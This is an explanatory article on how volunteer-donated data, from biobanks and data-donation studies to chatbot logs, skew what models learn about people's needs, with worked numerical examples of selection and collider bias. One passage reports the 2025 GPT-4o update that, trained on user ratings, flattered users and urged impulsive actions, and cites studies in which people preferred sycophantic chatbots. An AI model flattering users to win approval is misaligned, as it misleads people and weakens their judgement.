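# Volunteer-donated data and the skew it introduces in what models learn about people's needs

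## What volunteer-donated data are and how they reach a model

Volunteer-donated data are records that people choose to give for research or to build software. A well-known example is UK Biobank, a British store of blood samples, body measurements and health records. Between 2006 and 2010 it sent letters to 9,238,453 people aged 40 to 69 who lived near one of its 22 assessment centres. Of these, 503,317 (5.45%) joined (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017, *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants*). Developers now train disease models on these data. One of them, Delphi-2M, predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's medical history (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025, *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*).

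The 5.45% who took part in UK Biobank are not representative of the 9.2 million people invited. A *donor* is a person who chose to contribute data to a biobank, research project, open dataset or public reporting system. The *target population is* the people to whom someone means to apply a model's conclusions or predictions, so it depends on the use and can change while the data stay the same. In *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024) took everyone invited as the target. If a doctor tried Delphi-2M on her own patients, they would be the target. Chiolero (2026), in *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*, argues that researchers should name the target explicitly, because even a random sample of one population may be a poor guide to another.

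The *participation probability* is the chance that a person with given characteristics ends up in the dataset. In UK Biobank it was 8.3% for people from the least deprived areas and 3.1% for people from the most deprived. The data become skewed when this probability varies with the thing one wants to measure. A low probability alone does not skew them. If every invited person had had the same 5.45% chance, the donors would have been a very large random sample.

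*Volunteer bias* is the gap between an estimate made from donors and the true value in the target population, caused by who donates. Measuring it requires a *reference sample*, which is a census, register or random survey that shows what the target population looks like. van Alten and colleagues took a random 5% of the records from the 2011 census, which had a 95% response rate, and kept only those matching the ages and places that UK Biobank had invited. In that sample 9.3% of people reported poor health, compared with 4.4% of donors, so the volunteer bias in this figure is 4.9 percentage points. These shares imply participation probabilities of roughly 2.6% for people in poor health and 5.7% for everyone else, so people in poor health were less than half as likely to be in the data.

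Volunteers can also differ from other people in ways that a census can't reveal. Catalog of Bias' *Volunteer bias*, an entry in an online reference work on errors in health research, notes that they can have different attitudes to a study and to the institution running it, and that further people drop out at follow-up. Volunteer bias damages some results more than others. *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* (2026), a guide to errors in the search for trait-related genes, lists predictive models among the things that generalize less well when participants are unusual. It also says that an association between a gene variant and a trait may still hold if, after adjusting for the measured characteristics, participation is unrelated to that association.

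### Forms of donation

Biobanks collect biological samples and health data, usually with permission to follow the donor's medical records for years. In citizen science and public reporting, people contribute observations of their surroundings, such as a bird count, an air sensor reading or a complaint to the city about a broken street light. Places and problems, as well as people, can be missing from these data. Open speech collections such as Mozilla's Common Voice ask volunteers to read sentences aloud so that developers can train speech recognition. If few people with a particular accent donate, the collection will have few examples of it.

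People can also ask a technology company for the data it holds on them and pass the file on to researchers. This is called digital data donation. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026), which describes a system for such transfers, warns that people who are willing to donate often do not complete the donation. Data trusts place trustees between donors and data users. The trustees manage the data, or rights over it, on the donors' behalf.

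Chat logs are a newer form of donated data. To build WildChat, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed, on two successive screens, to have the conversation collected and released. The first full release held just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses, and the largest so far runs to July 2025. WildChat's users gave no ratings, as *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of chatbot response times, notes, so the logs show what people asked for but not which answers they liked. Votes come from sites such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two models and pick one. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of how chat habits form, names Chatbot Arena as one source of the logs in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of a million conversations.

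There is no census of chatbot users to compare chat logs against. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) acknowledges that the demographics of WildChat's users are unclear because they are anonymous. Since WildChat required no payment or account, the paper suggests that its users may have had lower incomes, lived where ChatGPT is banned, or wanted to test the model's limits. The closest substitute for a reference sample is another company's records. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with a random sample of Microsoft Bing Copilot users and found that WildChat over-represents experienced, heavy users.

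Developers can train a model on donated data from the start, as with Delphi-2M, or use the data to adjust an existing model. Zhao and colleagues further trained Llama-2, an open language model from Meta, on WildChat to make a chatbot. They also held back 14,743 conversations for WildBench, a test on which developers score other models. Testing deserves as much attention as training, because a test set made from the same kind of donors cannot expose what all those donors have in common, and a model can score well on it while failing the people who never took part.

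### Diagnoses, requests and ratings as signs of need

Donated data record what happens to people (diagnoses), what they ask for (requests and reports) and what they prefer (ratings). A developer may infer people's needs from these traces, but none of them is need itself. *A taxonomy of social need* (Bradshaw, 1972) explains why by separating four meanings of "need". Normative need is a shortfall from a standard that experts set. Felt need is what people say they want when asked. Expressed need is felt need turned into action, as when a person applies for a service. People have comparative need when they resemble those who receive a service but do not receive it themselves.

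The last of these comes close to what a predictive model does when it takes the characteristics of people with a recorded outcome and looks for others who share them. Bradshaw gave the example of health authorities that listed babies for special attention because they were delivered by forceps or had older mothers. He also noted the difficulty of deciding which characteristics matter. If the original recipients were unrepresentative, their characteristics will be a poor guide to everyone else's needs.

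Even clinicians' diagnoses give an incomplete picture of disease, because a diagnosis enters the record only after someone has noticed a problem, seen a doctor, had a test and received a code for the result. UK Biobank staff took blood from participants at enrolment whether or not anyone suspected illness, so the results can be used to check the records. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared those blood values with the medical records of 186,449 participants. Of the people with values in the diabetes range, 19% had no diagnosis or treatment on record. The share was 32% for reduced kidney function and 62% for anaemia. A single abnormal value is not a diagnosis, and some of these abnormalities would have been temporary. Among people whose anaemia was still unrecorded at a repeat visit some years later, only 26% still had values in the anaemia range.

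Even so, the choice of label mattered when Jeong and colleagues trained models to choose which undiagnosed people a doctor should test. Gradient boosting models, a standard type for tabular data, found 23% to 29% fewer people with disease-range values when they learned from recorded diagnoses than when they learned from the blood tests. Checking the models against later medical records would not have revealed the problem. Among the anaemia models, the one that best predicted later diagnoses had the lowest AUC for anaemia at enrolment. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it. Under-recording was not always worse among more deprived participants. Doctors recorded anaemia within five years more often in the most deprived fifth than in the least deprived, by 11 percentage points.

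Requests are expressed need, and much need is never expressed. Bradshaw listed the obstacles to asking for help: stigma, distance, charges, off-putting procedures and not knowing that a service exists. He also observed that some people may ask for help without "really needing it", so a count of requests can overstate need as well as understate it. Asking people directly about their needs does not fully solve this, because the questions can end up measuring something else. Ding, Alavi Toussi and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Caregiver Needs' Assessment Tools for Family and Friend Caregivers*, reviewed 19 questionnaires for people who look after a relative or friend and found that many measured strain or its effects instead of asking what support the carer needed.

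Ratings record what a person likes at the moment of rating. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. Among other changes, it added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Users in a small trial before the launch had seemed to like the model.

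Experiments have since reproduced the pattern. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) told one version of a chatbot to put accuracy before agreement and left another unchanged. When a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer, the version told to prioritise accuracy was right on 81.9% of questions, compared with 59.6% for the unchanged one. Across two studies with 398 people, participants found the more accurate version less respectful and less satisfying, although the emails they wrote with its help were no worse. They rated versions told to be extra agreeable no higher than the unchanged one, so people seem to have penalised resistance more than they rewarded flattery.

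Other results support the main point. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality even though such answers could impair their judgement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried three chatbots and chose one to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, and they were no more likely than the others to give useful advice as their reason. People also need more than accuracy, as someone in distress may want comfort first. Naveed and Fain assigned their participants to versions at random, so the gap between approval and accuracy cannot have come from who picked which assistant, and it would remain even if every user of a chatbot left a rating.

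A model cannot distinguish a need that nobody recorded from the absence of a need. A person with unrecorded anaemia still appears in health data, but a developer who trains a model on diagnoses labels that person as healthy. Someone who never asked for help or complained does not appear in a chat log or a city's list of complaints.

### How volunteer bias differs from other errors

Collecting more data from volunteers reduces random error, but it does not reduce volunteer bias if the new donors resemble the old ones. Chiolero recounts a survey of American Facebook users in early 2021 that drew 250,000 responses a week and still overestimated the uptake of Covid-19 vaccines by 17 percentage points. A simple random sample of that size would have had a margin of error of about 0.2 points. An online panel that followed good survey practice came close to the official figure with about 1,000 responses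 a week.

Wrong labels can mislead a model even when the data include everyone. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* defines label bias as using a biased stand-in for what one would ideally predict. The best-known case is an algorithm that ranked patients for extra care by their expected costs. Black patients had less access to care and therefore lower costs, and Obermeyer and colleagues found that the algorithm underrated their needs. Recruiting more patients would not have fixed this, because the algorithm used cost as a measure of need. The finding concerns one algorithm at one medical centre, a limitation that *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* repeats from the original study.

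A group can be small in donated data without being under-represented. In UK Biobank, 1.6% of participants described themselves as Black, compared with 1.5% of the same age range in the 2001 census, so by that measure the group is not under-represented. But there are almost 59 white donors for every Black donor, which gives a model far fewer examples from which to learn any pattern particular to the smaller group. The white share of donors, 94.6%, looks either representative or nearly six percentage points too high, depending on the reference sample. Fry and colleagues compared it with 94.5% in the 2001 census and 91.3% in the 2011 census, while van Alten and colleagues arrived at 88.8% for the areas that received invitations.

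People who work with donated data can address volunteer bias in four main ways. Inverse probability weighting weights each donor in inverse proportion to their probability of taking part, so a UK Biobank donor from the most deprived areas would count for about 32 people and one from the least deprived areas for about 12. Post-stratification adjusts the weight of each group, so that women, who are 54.6% of the donors but 50.8% of the people invited, contribute 50.8% of the result. Targeted recruitment means seeking out people whom an open invitation tends to miss. Governance changes can alter who holds the data, who may use them, and whether people must agree to be included (opt-in) or are included unless they object (opt-out).

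## Who donates: the steps from invitation to usable data

All four remedies depend on knowing who is missing, and people can be lost at any of several steps. To end up in a dataset, a person has to receive an invitation, agree to it, have the right equipment and the skill to use it, and finish the procedure. If the project runs for years, she also has to stay in it, and if a developer wants to train a model on her data, she has to have allowed that use. Her participation probability is the product of her chances of completing each step, given that she completed the earlier ones.

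Suppose two groups of 1,000 people are equally willing to donate, and 40% of those who receive an invitation agree. In group A, invitations reach 90% of people, 80% of those who agree obtain their data, and 75% of those complete the upload, which leaves 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 216 donors. In group B, invitations reach 70% of people, half of those who agree obtain their data, and half of those complete the upload, which leaves 70 donors. Group A has about three times as many donors, although the widest gap at any one step was 80% against 50%. A survey that asked only about willingness would have shown no difference between the groups.

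Hase and Haim (2024), in *Can We Get Rid of Bias?*, use a framework that names the bias arising at each stage. Coverage bias comes from people the researchers had no way to invite, and sampling bias from how they chose among the rest. Nonresponse bias comes from people who will not or cannot take part. Compliance bias comes from people who request their data but give up while waiting for it, and consent bias from people who look at the file and decide to hand over only part of it or nothing. These are hard to separate in practice because, when no file arrives, researchers often can't tell whether the person refused or got stuck.

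### Willing people who do not donate

Most of the detailed evidence comes from digital data donation. Researchers usually put the donation request at the end of a survey, so they also have survey answers from people who refuse or give up.

Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, surveyed 1,092 German Facebook users in December 2021 and offered them €2 for a further five-minute task. The 913 who continued then learned that they would have to download two files from Facebook, one listing their log-in times and the other the interests Facebook had inferred for them, add a code to each file name, and upload the files to a separate site. Of the 913, 725 (79%) said they were willing, and 345 (38% of the 913, or 48% of the willing) sent at least one file that the researchers could match to a survey response. The abstract's "around one-third"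 fits the 345 as a share of everyone surveyed (32%), but not as a share of the willing.

People who refused to donate gave different reasons from people who were willing but didn't donate. Of the 140 refusers who gave a reason, 24% wanted to protect their privacy and 20% feared misuse of the data. Of the 41 willing people who gave one, 83% reported a technical problem. The researchers also received 38 files they couldn't match to anyone, partly because some donors had left out the code, so the study probably counts a few donors as non-donors.

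Donors and non-donors reported using Facebook equally often, which is somewhat reassuring. But everyone in this panel already had tracking software on a computer or phone, so the study compared people who share a lot of data with people who share slightly more. The researchers expect willingness to donate to be lower in the general population.

Keusch, Struminskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Data Donation as a Method to Measure Physical Activity in Older Adults*, used a better sample, a Dutch panel recruited through random draws from the population register. They asked members aged 50 and over to donate the step counts or travel distances stored by their phones. Of the 2,086 people in the analysis, 91% had a suitable phone. About 32% of those phone owners were willing to donate, 58% of the willing started the donation and 72% of the starters finished. In the end, 256 people donated, or 12%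 of those in the analysis.

Older people were less likely to complete each step. With other characteristics held equal, people aged 80 and over were 19 percentage points less likely than those aged 50 to 54 to own a suitable phone, 14 points less likely to agree, and 44 points less likely to start once they had agreed. Among iPhone owners, about 36% of the youngest group donated, compared with 3% of the oldest.

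Donation rates also varied by phone, from 7% to 23%. Apple's health app had the highest rate and the shortest instructions, at nine steps, compared with 11 for Google's location history and 17 for Samsung's health app. People choose their own phones, so the extra steps may not explain the whole difference, but whatever the cause, the dataset underrepresents owners of phones that made donating harder.

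The table adds Hase and Haim's two German samples, whose members could donate records from up to four social media platforms.

| Study | People asked or surveyed | Willing | Donated | Donors as a share of the willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues, Facebook users | 913 | 79% | 38% | 48% |
| Keusch, Struminskaya and colleagues, Dutch adults over 50 | 2,086 | 29% | 12% | 42% |
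| Hase and Haim, students | 345 | 63% | 20% | about 32% |
| Hase and Haim, online panel | 2,039 | 52% | 12% | about 23% |

Asking people whether they would donate doesn't reliably show who will. Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025), in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, put hypothetical requests to survey respondents and sent the same people a real request nine months later. Stated willingness and actual donation had a correlation of only 0.28. Attitudes were more closely tied to stated willingness, while demographic characteristics were more closely tied to actual donation. Hase and Haim made the real request immediately after asking about willingness, and found that largely the same traits predicted both. The nine-month gap may explain some of the difference between the two studies' findings.

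*Opting in but not Donating?*, a study of the 2025 German federal election, treats opting in and completing the donation as separate stages. The researchers asked people in an election survey to donate their Google Search data and tested whether naming Google in the invitation made a difference. They analysed the results with a bivariate probit model with partial observability. A probit model uses a person's characteristics to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The bivariate version has one equation for opting in and another for completing, and it allows the unmeasured influences on the two to be correlated, since someone who is unusually keen may also be unusually persistent. Observability is partial because the researchers cannot see whether people who refused could have managed the upload.

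Younger people were more likely both to opt in and to complete the donation. Men and women differed only in willingness, and education made no systematic difference. Naming Google affected willingness but not completion. Green voters were more willing than others. Both Green voters and voters of the FDP, a pro-market liberal party, were more likely to complete the donation. These party differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and education, so correcting the sample on those three traits would not have removed them.

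The political skew can be much larger. In *Political content on tiktok* (2025), DIZH, a digitalisation programme run by Zurich's universities, describes an analysis of feeds from 681 TikTok users around the same election. Most of these donors said they had voted for the Greens or the Left, which together won about a fifth of the national vote. TikTok's users are younger than the electorate, which explains part of the gap.

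### Staying in and allowing reuse

Some projects need people to donate more than once because each file covers only a short period. Instagram's files, for example, covered only seven days of viewing when Wedel and Ohme ran the study reported in *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* (2026). They asked 2,318 German social media users for data in the late summer of 2024, and 297 (12.8%) donated. When they asked again about six months later, 68% of those donors gave nothing, because they had either left the study or declined.

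The donation rate in the second round was a little higher, at 14.0%, but only half of the original participants were still taking part. Of the original 2,318, 94 people (4.1%) donated both times. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because Facebook changed the layout of its files during the study and the researchers' software failed to read an unknown number of them.

Donors could also delete entries before sending their files. In the first round 13.5% did so, often removing most of the entries in the categories they edited (80% on average for Facebook). They tended to remove comments, searches and the names of accounts they followed. Nobody deleted their TikTok viewing history, which consists of times and links that reveal little at a glance. People often say what they want in their own words in comments and searches, so these deletions remove useful data for a model meant to learn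 about needs. The donors who deleted entries were also younger, with an average age of 31 compared with 38 for other donors.

Permission to use data for research may not extend to training a commercial model. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) had 205 Swiss residents try a chatbot that answered questions about upcoming ballots. They then asked the participants to donate the conversation to help train an open-source language model, and 91.7% agreed. A company would probably get a far lower rate, since this request came from a non-commercial Swiss project and involved no files to download. The donation was simulated, but participants did not know this when they decided.

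About half of the participants could set conditions, and 67.6% of those limited use to academic research. A company would have had access to at most a third of these conversations. Participants were more likely to agree to donate if they were younger or more educated.

### Which characteristics predict donation

*Improving Participation in Data Donation Studies* (2025) is a systematic review of what makes people take part. Its preprint, *A Systematic Review on Willingness to Donate Social Media Data*, covered 37 articles and linked willingness to donate to concerns about sensitive data, privacy and control, as well as to the complexity of the process and individual characteristics. Studies that followed non-donors give more detail.

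Privacy comes up whenever researchers ask people why they refused, but general concern about privacy often fails to predict who will donate. It had no significant effect in the Facebook study. It made no clear difference in the Dutch study of older adults either, though people who rated their personal information as more private were less willing to donate. People seem to react to the particular data requested. When Keusch, Struminskaya and colleagues showed a random half of their participants an example of the data they would donate, willingness fell by five points.

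In the Facebook and Dutch studies, people who trusted researchers were more willing to donate their data and more likely to progress through the later steps. But among those willing to donate, people who distrusted Facebook were more likely to complete the donation, and older adults who distrusted technology companies were more likely to start it. Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues suggest that people who distrusted Facebook wanted to find out what it knew about them. If so, donated platform data may overrepresent people who are wary of the platform.

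Digital skill is the other fairly dependable predictor. People with good technical skills were over-represented by 11 points among Hase and Haim's student donors and by 14 points among their panel donors. Among older Dutch adults, willingness to donate rose by three points with each extra activity they did on their phones. Hase and Haim also tried technical help, personal reports and appeals to the public good, but none of these raised donation rates.

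The evidence on age, sex, education and politics is mixed. Bruns (2026), in *How Representative Are Data Donations?*, reports a conference talk by Ernesto de León, whose project invited about 4,600 people from a Dutch probability sample and received data from 500. The donors were older and more educated than the full sample. In the German election study, donors were younger, with no clear difference in education, and in the Facebook study neither age nor education mattered. Women were about seven points less willing than men to donate in both the Facebook study and the study of older Dutch adults, but in an earlier study of Dutch teenagers on Instagram, donors were more often girls. Left-leaning people were over-represented in both of Hase and Haim's German samples, while de León's Dutch donors leaned less to the left than the people invited.

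Some of this inconsistency arises because the same trait can make people more likely to complete one step and less likely to complete another. Among the older Dutch adults, men were five percentage points less likely than women to own a suitable phone but more willing to donate if they had one. A study's age range also matters, because the difference between 55 and 80 probably affects a person's ability to export a data file more than the difference between 25 and 50.

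### Why similar demographics do not mean similar needs

Suppose half the people in every combination of age, sex and education use a platform to follow the news. If 15% of these news users donate their data but only 5% of everyone else does, the donors will match the population on all three traits, but 75% of them will be news users, compared with 50% of the population.

Hase and Haim found something similar in their study of how people engage with news on social media. They found no consistent demographic bias among their donors, but some students told interviewers that they would not donate because they never used the platforms for news, which made their data "unimportant". In the larger sample, donors also used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube more often than the people surveyed. The evidence from the students is anecdotal, but it shows how what a researcher wants to measure can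 itself determine who donates.

The older Dutch donors had about the same rate of chronic illness as the full sample, but people who had the most difficulty with everyday tasks were under-represented by almost 14 points, and those in moderate or bad health by five. A developer who checked only the rate of chronic illness would miss the shortage of people whose health most restricts their lives.

What people can donate also depends on what has happened to them and how much of it they recorded. *Donate or Create?* (2025) asked some participants for real social media posts about particular emotions and asked others to write new ones. People asked for real posts declined more often than those asked to write new ones, and they finished more often when the emotion was joy. Those who declined cited privacy and a lack of suitable posts. Among people asked to write new posts, the number who declined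 did not vary with the emotion, so the difficulty seems to lie in finding real posts about unhappier events. A model trained on the donated posts would have fewer examples of those events to learn from.

Studies of chat histories can select people by their needs before anyone donates. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied how often people ask a chatbot to judge or decide a personal matter for them, such as whether to quit a job. The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. To qualify, people had to use ChatGPT or Claude regularly for personal matters and have more than 50 past conversations. Of 932 people who started the screening survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished the study. An AI model labelled their 140,834 messages, and the researchers received the labels without the text.

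For a given donor, the odds that a personal question was a request for this kind of verdict rose by about 40% a year. Measuring such a change requires a long history, but that requirement excludes anyone who tried a chatbot a few times and found it useless. It probably also makes these requests look more common than they are. In ThoughtTrace, a separate collection of conversations from 1,058 people, Cheng and colleagues found more of these requests among people who used AI at least weekly than among people who did not use it regularly. Matching the 52 donors to the population by age and sex would not correct for this bias.

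De León's results are more encouraging. His donors differed from the full sample in personality, politics and digital skill. However, the relationships between people's characteristics and their use of news, social media and search engines were often similar in both groups, though some changed direction. Donated data can therefore be a reasonable guide to which people have a need, even if estimates of how many have it are wrong.

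## How self-selection becomes error in a model

An invented example shows how much self-selection can distort an estimate of need. A council has 1,000,000 residents, of whom 200,000 (20%) need care at home. The council doesn't know this, so it invites everyone to donate their health records. The donors include 1% of the people who need care (2,000) and 4% of the other 800,000 residents (32,000). Only 5.9% of the 34,000 donors need care. If the council plans from that figure, it will provide for about 59,000 people and leave out about 141,000 who need care.

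Suppose a bigger campaign raises the two participation probabilities to 10% and 40%. The council now has 340,000 donors, of whom 20,000 need care. The share is still 5.9% because it depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which hasn't changed. The usual margin of error accounts for the number of donors but not for how they came to donate, so it falls from about 0.25 percentage points to 0.08, and the same wrong estimate appears about three times as precise.

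### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how much such data are worth after an agency asked him whether to trust a 5% survey sample or administrative records covering 80% of a population. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error in an average always equals the product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

f is the share of the target population who donate, and σ is the standard deviation of the trait, which measures how much people differ in it. ρ is the correlation between donating and having the trait across the whole target population, including people who don't donate. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. The formula is a rearrangement of the definition of an average, so it holds however people came to donate, as long as the recorded values are true.

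In the home-care example, f is 0.034, so the middle term is √(0.966/0.034) = 5.33. Needing care is a yes-or-no trait that 20% of residents have, so σ is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. Calculating ρ starts with the share of residents who both need care and donate, which is 0.002. If need and donation were unrelated, that share would be 0.2 × 0.034 = 0.0068. The difference, −0.0048, is the covariance, and dividing it by the standard deviations of donating (0.181) and of needing care (0.4) gives a ρ of −0.066. The error is therefore −0.066 × 5.33 × 0.4 = −0.141, which matches the 14.1-point gap between the 5.9% of donors who need care and the 20% of all residents who do.

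A simple random sample of n people typically misses the true share by about σ/√n. Setting 0.4/√n equal to 0.141 gives an n of about 8, which is the donors' effective sample size. The council could have estimated the share about as accurately by questioning eight residents picked at random. Meng's general formula, f/(1 − f) divided by ρ², gives the same result.

Correlations much weaker than −0.066 can make a large sample far less accurate, even though −0.066 would itself look negligible in most research. Meng estimated from a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election that the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

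Random sampling avoids this because it keeps ρ very small, at around one divided by the square root of the population size. When people select themselves, nothing forces ρ to shrink as the population grows. If ρ stays the same, the error relative to that of a random sample of equal size grows with the square root of the population. Meng calls this the Law of Large Populations, and warns that "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves" if we ignore data quality.

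The law holds only if ρ stays fixed, and ρ may change when a project recruits more people. In the council's bigger campaign, the middle term of the identity falls from 5.33 to 1.39, but ρ goes from −0.066 to −0.25, and the two changes cancel exactly. So a developer can't measure ρ once and assume it will hold for a larger version of the dataset. Nor can anyone calculate ρ from the donors alone, since the data contain no non-donors for comparison. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), a machine-learning paper on passively collected data, reaches a conclusion similar to Meng's, that quantity makes up poorly for bad sampling.

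### A test with vaccine surveys

Covid-19 vaccination offered a rare chance to check large surveys against the truth, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the results of three online surveys, including the Facebook survey and the small online panel mentioned earlier, with the CDC's count of adults who had received at least one dose.

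| Survey | Typical number of responses | How people entered | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Random draws from active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a round | Random draws from households with a known phone number or email address | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a round | A panel recruited by post, with tablets and internet access for those who lacked them | 4.2 points |

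Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox Harvard researchers say* (2021) reports that the Facebook survey estimated that 70% of adults were vaccinated by the end of May, while the CDC figure was 53%. A random sample of about nine people would typically be off by that much. Bradley and colleagues put the survey's effective sample size below 10 in April. With 250,000 responses from a population of roughly 255 million adults, a correlation of only about 0.01 between responding and being vaccinated is enough to produce the May error.

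Both large surveys began with random draws, so they had more control over who took part than a project that accepts anyone who turns up. They still missed people who didn't use Facebook, had no contact details on file or ignored the invitation. Even after adjustment for age and sex, the Facebook survey under-represented adults without a college degree by nearly 20 points, and these adults were less likely to be vaccinated. But education can't be the whole explanation, because the Household Pulse adjusted for education and race and its vaccination estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues suggest politics and rural residence as possible causes, since neither survey adjusted for them.

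The errors had been only a few points in January. Their growth after that doesn't have to mean that people's willingness to answer surveys changed. Early in the year, vaccination depended mostly on who was eligible. Later it depended more on who wanted a vaccine, and those people may also have been more likely to answer surveys. A dataset can therefore become more biased about a need even if the same kinds of people keep donating data.

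*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an earlier version of the study, mainly argues that Meng's framework leaves out survey errors other than sampling bias and doesn't settle whether a survey is good enough to follow trends. Bradley and colleagues accept part of this, since they calculated ρ from the total error, which includes any effect of question wording or false answers. It is therefore harder to say how much of the error came from self-selection, though the total error is no smaller. On trends, both large surveys overstated how fast vaccination was rising.

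Even if the CDC's count was off by 5% in either direction, the Facebook survey's error would be between 14 and 20 points, which is very large for a survey of that size. These results don't show that small surveys are reliable in general. Of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked, two also missed the CDC figure. Axios–Ipsos did well because of how it recruited people.

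### How self-selection creates false associations

Researchers often care less about how common a trait is than about which traits occur together, and self-selection can distort that as well. Suppose poor health and low education each affect half of a population of 1,000,000 and are unrelated, so each of the four possible combinations contains 250,000 people. If 8% of people with neither trait donate their data, 4% of those with one trait and 1% of those with both, the donors are as follows:

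| | Good health | Poor health | Share in poor health |
|---|---|---|---|
| More educated donors | 20,000 | 10,000 | 33% |
| Less educated donors | 10,000 | 2,500 | 20% |

In the population, half of each education group is in poor health. Among donors, the less educated appear healthier than the more educated, because most of the less educated people in poor health have dropped out. A model trained on these data would learn that low education predicts good health. This is collider bias, a false or distorted association that arises because both traits affect who is in the data.

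The false association arises because having both traits reduces participation by more than the two separate effects combined would. Low education halves participation among healthy people, from 8% to 4%. If it also halved participation among people in poor health, from 4% to 2%, there would be 5,000 donors with both traits instead of 2,500, and a third of the donors in each education group would be in poor health. That share would still be wrong, but the false association would disappear. Developers usually know that poor health and low education both discourage people from donating, but they rarely know how the two combine.

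One way to look for this kind of bias is to test for an association that cannot be real. *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* gives the example of gene variants for heart disease that predict hair colour, but warns that such a result can have other causes and that finding no such association doesn't rule out selection bias. In data from UK Biobank and the genetic testing company 23andMe, genes outside the sex chromosomes appear to influence whether a person is male or female, although no known biological mechanism could cause this. The pattern is absent from datasets with more passive enrolment. *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes* attributes it to participation bias that differs between the sexes.

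### What a predictive model gets right and wrong

A predictive model uses inputs, such as age, to estimate the chance of an outcome, such as needing care. It can make two kinds of error, which require separate checks. A ranking error puts people in the wrong order of risk, and a calibration error makes predicted rates differ from actual rates. A council with 10,000 care assessments to offer mainly needs the right order, while a council deciding how many carers to hire needs the right rates. Whether a model trained on donors' data gets the order or the rates right depends on what drives donation.

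| What donation depends on | Predicted rates | Order of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's inputs | Right, but imprecise where donors are few | Right, with the same limit |
| The outcome too, equally strongly at all values of the inputs | Wrong | Right |
| The outcome too, more strongly at some values than at others | Wrong | Can be wrong |

Donation may depend only on an input to the model, such as age. Suppose the council has 200,000 residents aged 80 and over, half of whom need care, and 800,000 younger residents, of whom 12.5% do. If 1% of the older residents and 4% of the younger ones donate data, regardless of need, then 14.7% of donors need care, compared with 20% of all residents. But within each age group, donors need care at the same rate as other residents, so a model that predicts need from age learns the correct rates of 50% and 12.5%. Applying the model to all residents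 therefore gives the correct overall rate.

This works only if the model includes the input that affects donation. A model without age would learn rates that were too low. The model also has to be flexible enough to learn a different pattern in each part of the data. A model that assumes need rises in a straight line with age will mostly fit the younger donors, who are more numerous, and may miss a steep rise among the very old. Even a flexible model needs enough examples. If 20 people over 95 donate and half of them need care, the margin of error for that group is about 22 percentage points either way. If none donate, the model can only extrapolate from younger people.

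A developer who tested this model on donors would also underestimate how well it ranks people. Its AUC is 0.58 among the donors but 0.69 in the whole population, because the population has a larger share of older people for the model to tell apart from the young.

In the first example, people who need care donate at a quarter of the rate of everyone else. Suppose this holds whatever their age or circumstances. Then the odds of needing care (the chance that someone needs it divided by the chance that they don't) are a quarter of their true value among donors. A group whose true rate is 50% (odds of 1) has a rate of 20% among donors (odds of 1/4), and a group whose true rate is 80% (odds of 4) has a rate of 50% (odds of 1). If the council offers an assessment to anyone with a predicted risk above 50%, it will pass over people whose true risk is between 50% and 80%.

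Groups stay in the same order of risk, because every group's odds shrink by the same factor. The AUC is also the same among donors as in the population, because it compares people who need care with people who don't, and the donors of each kind are typical of that kind. So a developer could report an accurate AUC for a model whose predicted rates were far too low. Testing calibration on other donors wouldn't expose the problem.

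The ranking of groups by need can reverse when need discourages donation more in one group than in another. Suppose 30% of people who live alone need care, compared with 20% of those who live with family. Among people living alone, those who need care donate at a quarter of the rate of those who don't, perhaps because nobody is there to help with the upload. Among people living with family, need makes no difference to donation. The share of donors who need care is then 9.7% for people living alone and 20% for people living with family. A model trained on the donors' data would prioritize people living with family, even though people living alone are more likely to need care.

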